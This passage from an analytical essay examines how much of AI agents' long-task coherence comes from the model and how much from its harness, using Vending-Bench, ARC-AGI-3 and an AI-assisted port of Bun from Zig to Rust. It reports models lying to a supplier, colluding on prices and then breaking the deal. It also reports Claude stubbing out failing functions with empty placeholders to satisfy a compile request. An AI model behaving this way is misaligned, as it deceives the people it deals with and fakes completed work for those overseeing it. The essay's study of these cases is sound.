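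Backlund and Petersson doubt that a full memory caused the collapses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 30,000-token memory was full after 51 days on average, but the model kept selling until day 102. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. This is reasonable evidence against long input as the sole cause. It is weaker evidence against forgetting, because the harness starts discarding old messages only once the memory is full, and seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point. In a second, more useful experiment, the researchers varied the memory of GPT-4o mini and found that it did worse with larger memories than with the smallest, the opposite of what we would expect if forgetting were the cause.

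Newer models seldom fail so dramatically. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a second version of the test that lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 ended the year with about $8,000. It also describes an earlier trial with a real kiosk in a newspaper's offices, where an AI agent went broke on purchases that included a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. Success in the simulation may therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles real customers.

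More recent complaints are about what models do to make money. Andon Labs, which runs the test, reports in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a competitive version with three models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

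GPT-5.6 Sol acted against its own proposal while still pursuing profit. A model can therefore pursue a goal steadily while breaking its commitments, and a final balance measures only its pursuit of the goal. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test with several vending sites, notes that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. The steady pursuit of profit also counts against the claim that these models have no aims beyond the next message, although in this case the people who wrote the instructions supplied the aim.

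### The same model in two harnesses

Vending-Bench gave every model the same simple harness. The effect of changing the harness is clearest in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. A model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and compacts long transcripts. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

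OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every time. It could still see its past moves and short notes, but it lost the oldest moves once the transcript passed 175,000 characters. The table compares the two reports. Their scores come from different sets of games, so small differences between the models mean little.

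| Model and games | ARC Prize's standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra with reasoning effort set to "none", semi-private games | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes the last row. Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness, so the software made more difference than the reasoning setting. This result also complicates OpenAI's explanation, because if the model did little reasoning, the harness had little to preserve. In that case, the gain may have come mostly from how the harness managed the transcript.

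TNW's title goes too far, though. Nothing in the reports suggests that the adapter contained any knowledge of the games. It gave the model back its own earlier work, and the harness determined how much of that work the model could use. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features and still scored only 38.3%, so the difference between it and Astra must come largely from the models, which determined how good the earlier work was.

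Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's own test. ARC Prize's verified results for Astra are better evidence, but if Strands' claim is correct, a good harness can make up for a large difference between models on this test.

In the standard harness, Astra chose what to carry forward in its notes. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. Others listed the positions of controls and a sequence of moves still to make. By the definition used in the Othello research, these notes are a representation of the game's current state, and anyone can read them in the context window. The games were new to Astra, so it can't have copied the notes from a description of them. With the adapter, at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the typical person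 on 96% of levels, which would be very hard without an accurate idea of how the games worked.

These results seem to conflict with those of Sinha and colleagues, who found that removing the history made models more accurate. The results probably differ because the histories contained different things. In the running sum, the model didn't need its old answers, and they could mislead it. In an unfamiliar game, the model's earlier reasoning contained everything it had discovered about the rules. A harness for long tasks therefore has to keep what the model has learned without keeping its mistakes, and storing more text keeps both.

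METR's time horizons describe a model and a harness together, because METR chooses a harness for each model after a trial on a small set of tasks. The horizons are a fair measure of what people can get done with a model, but they can't show how much of the coherence comes from the model rather than the harness.

### Translating half a million lines of code

Engineers can also build a harness in which no single run of the model has to stay coherent for very long. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a case from May 2026. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. He wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents several common kinds of memory error. He estimated that a small team would need a year, but he did it in eleven days using an early version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which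 bought Bun in 2025 and sells Claude, so he isn't a neutral source, but he gives an unusually full account of what went wrong.

Sumner began by spending about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should translate into Rust. Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide, and other instances then worked out how long the program needs each piece of data and put the results in a table. He read both documents and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Over the eleven days he ran about 50 workflows, each a loop that gave small jobs to many instances of Claude, with up to 64 working at once. One instance wrote the code, and at least two others looked for errors, seeing only the changes and not the reasoning behind them. Another instance then corrected the errors.

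In one case, the new code handed a block of memory to another part of the program to release later, then released it immediately. The other part would have kept using the released memory and then released it a second time. The code looked plausible and compiled, but a reviewer spotted the problem. The reviewer was the same model that wrote the code, but its context left out the writer's reasons for thinking the code was right. This arrangement resembles the cleaned transcripts in the running-sum experiment.

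Sumner also had to correct problems that the instances didn't fix themselves. Two minutes into the main run, they began overwriting one another's work, so he had the workflow changed to forbid the commands responsible. Later he asked for all the parts of the program to compile, and Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which met the request without serving its purpose. He noticed, and had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He spent most of the eleven days reading output and changing the loops.

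Much of the finished program's coherence came from outside the model. The Zig version had already established how the parts fitted together, much as J. K. Rowling had already made *Harry Potter* consistent before Llama reproduced it. Because of the guide, instances that never saw each other's work followed the same conventions. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, and Bun's existing tests, which contain a million checks, found many more. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, calls it crucial that these tests were written in a third language, so they could check the Rust version as easily as the Zig one.

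Unlike Llama, Claude had no Rust version to reproduce. Each instance had to work out what a piece of Zig code did, write Rust that did the same, and interpret any errors. The harness could repeat a failed step, but that would have achieved nothing if the new attempts had been no better than random. Within two days of the first full test, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and by May 14 all the tests passed on all six types of computer. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* puts the cost at roughly $165,000. In July, Willison found that his own copy of Claude Code already contained the Rust version.

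Nobody repeated the project with a weaker model in the same harness, or with the same model and no harness, so the contributions of the model and the harness can't be separated exactly. Sumner did not think that simply telling Claude to rewrite Bun without mistakes would have worked. Translation is also an unusually favourable case, because few long projects begin with a complete working example of the result and a million ways to check it.

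### Flocks of parrots

*Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) extends the phrase "stochastic parrot" to arrangements like Sumner's. It describes systems that combine many runs of language models as stacks of parrots, or a "stochastic flock". Salvaggio accepts that these systems are getting better, that they can rewrite code until it works, and that jokes about their mistakes no longer match most users' experience. But he argues that the models still don't intend anything by their output, and that nobody can hold them accountable for it. He also argues that combining them makes errors harder to trace, because each output becomes the next input and a mistake may stay hidden until it harms someone. He imagines a small town whose new scheduling program sends rubbish collection requests to a file that it deletes every night.

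Salvaggio's argument is stronger on accountability than on intent. A whole can have properties that its parts lack, so a combination of models without intentions could in principle have intentions, and Salvaggio would need to explain why this one doesn't. The accountability argument doesn't have this gap, because adding more instances of Claude to a workflow doesn't produce anyone who can be sued, dismissed or asked to apologize.

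On the opposing view, which returns to the mechanism, "haphazardly stitching together" sequences is a poor description of a component that uses notes and corrects errors. Astra's notes, the reviews of the Bun code, and the reasoning models that ignored a transcript full of wrong answers all support this. Defenders of the phrase can reply that a thermostat also corrects errors, and that the compiler and the tests found most of the errors in the Bun port. That is a good reason not to infer understanding from correction alone, but it doesn't justify "haphazardly", because an error message is useful only to a system whose next attempt depends on the message's content.

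Mitchell's distinction between language models and the systems built from them means both views can be right. In *On Flocks*, a later Cybernetic Forests essay, Salvaggio hesitates over his own metaphor, partly because of Mitchell's article. He still agrees with the parrot paper but quibbles with the phrase "without any reference to meaning", since in some fields a model's text would count as referring to meaning. He also insists that serious criticism of language models never depended on their being useless. He was answering the writer Dan Kagan-Kans, who had argued that describing AI as autocomplete was "maybe a defensible position" in 2023 but asked whether it still was.

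The evidence from long tasks favours Kagan-Kans on what the systems can do, but Salvaggio's concern is who answers for the result. For Bun, that is Sumner, who decided to merge the code and put his name to the account of it. But the change added more than a million lines, far more than anyone could read closely in eleven days, and he relied on the tests and on other instances of Claude to find errors in the code. He can take responsibility for the program as a manufacturer does for a product, but for most of its lines, no person could say from memory why they are written as they are.
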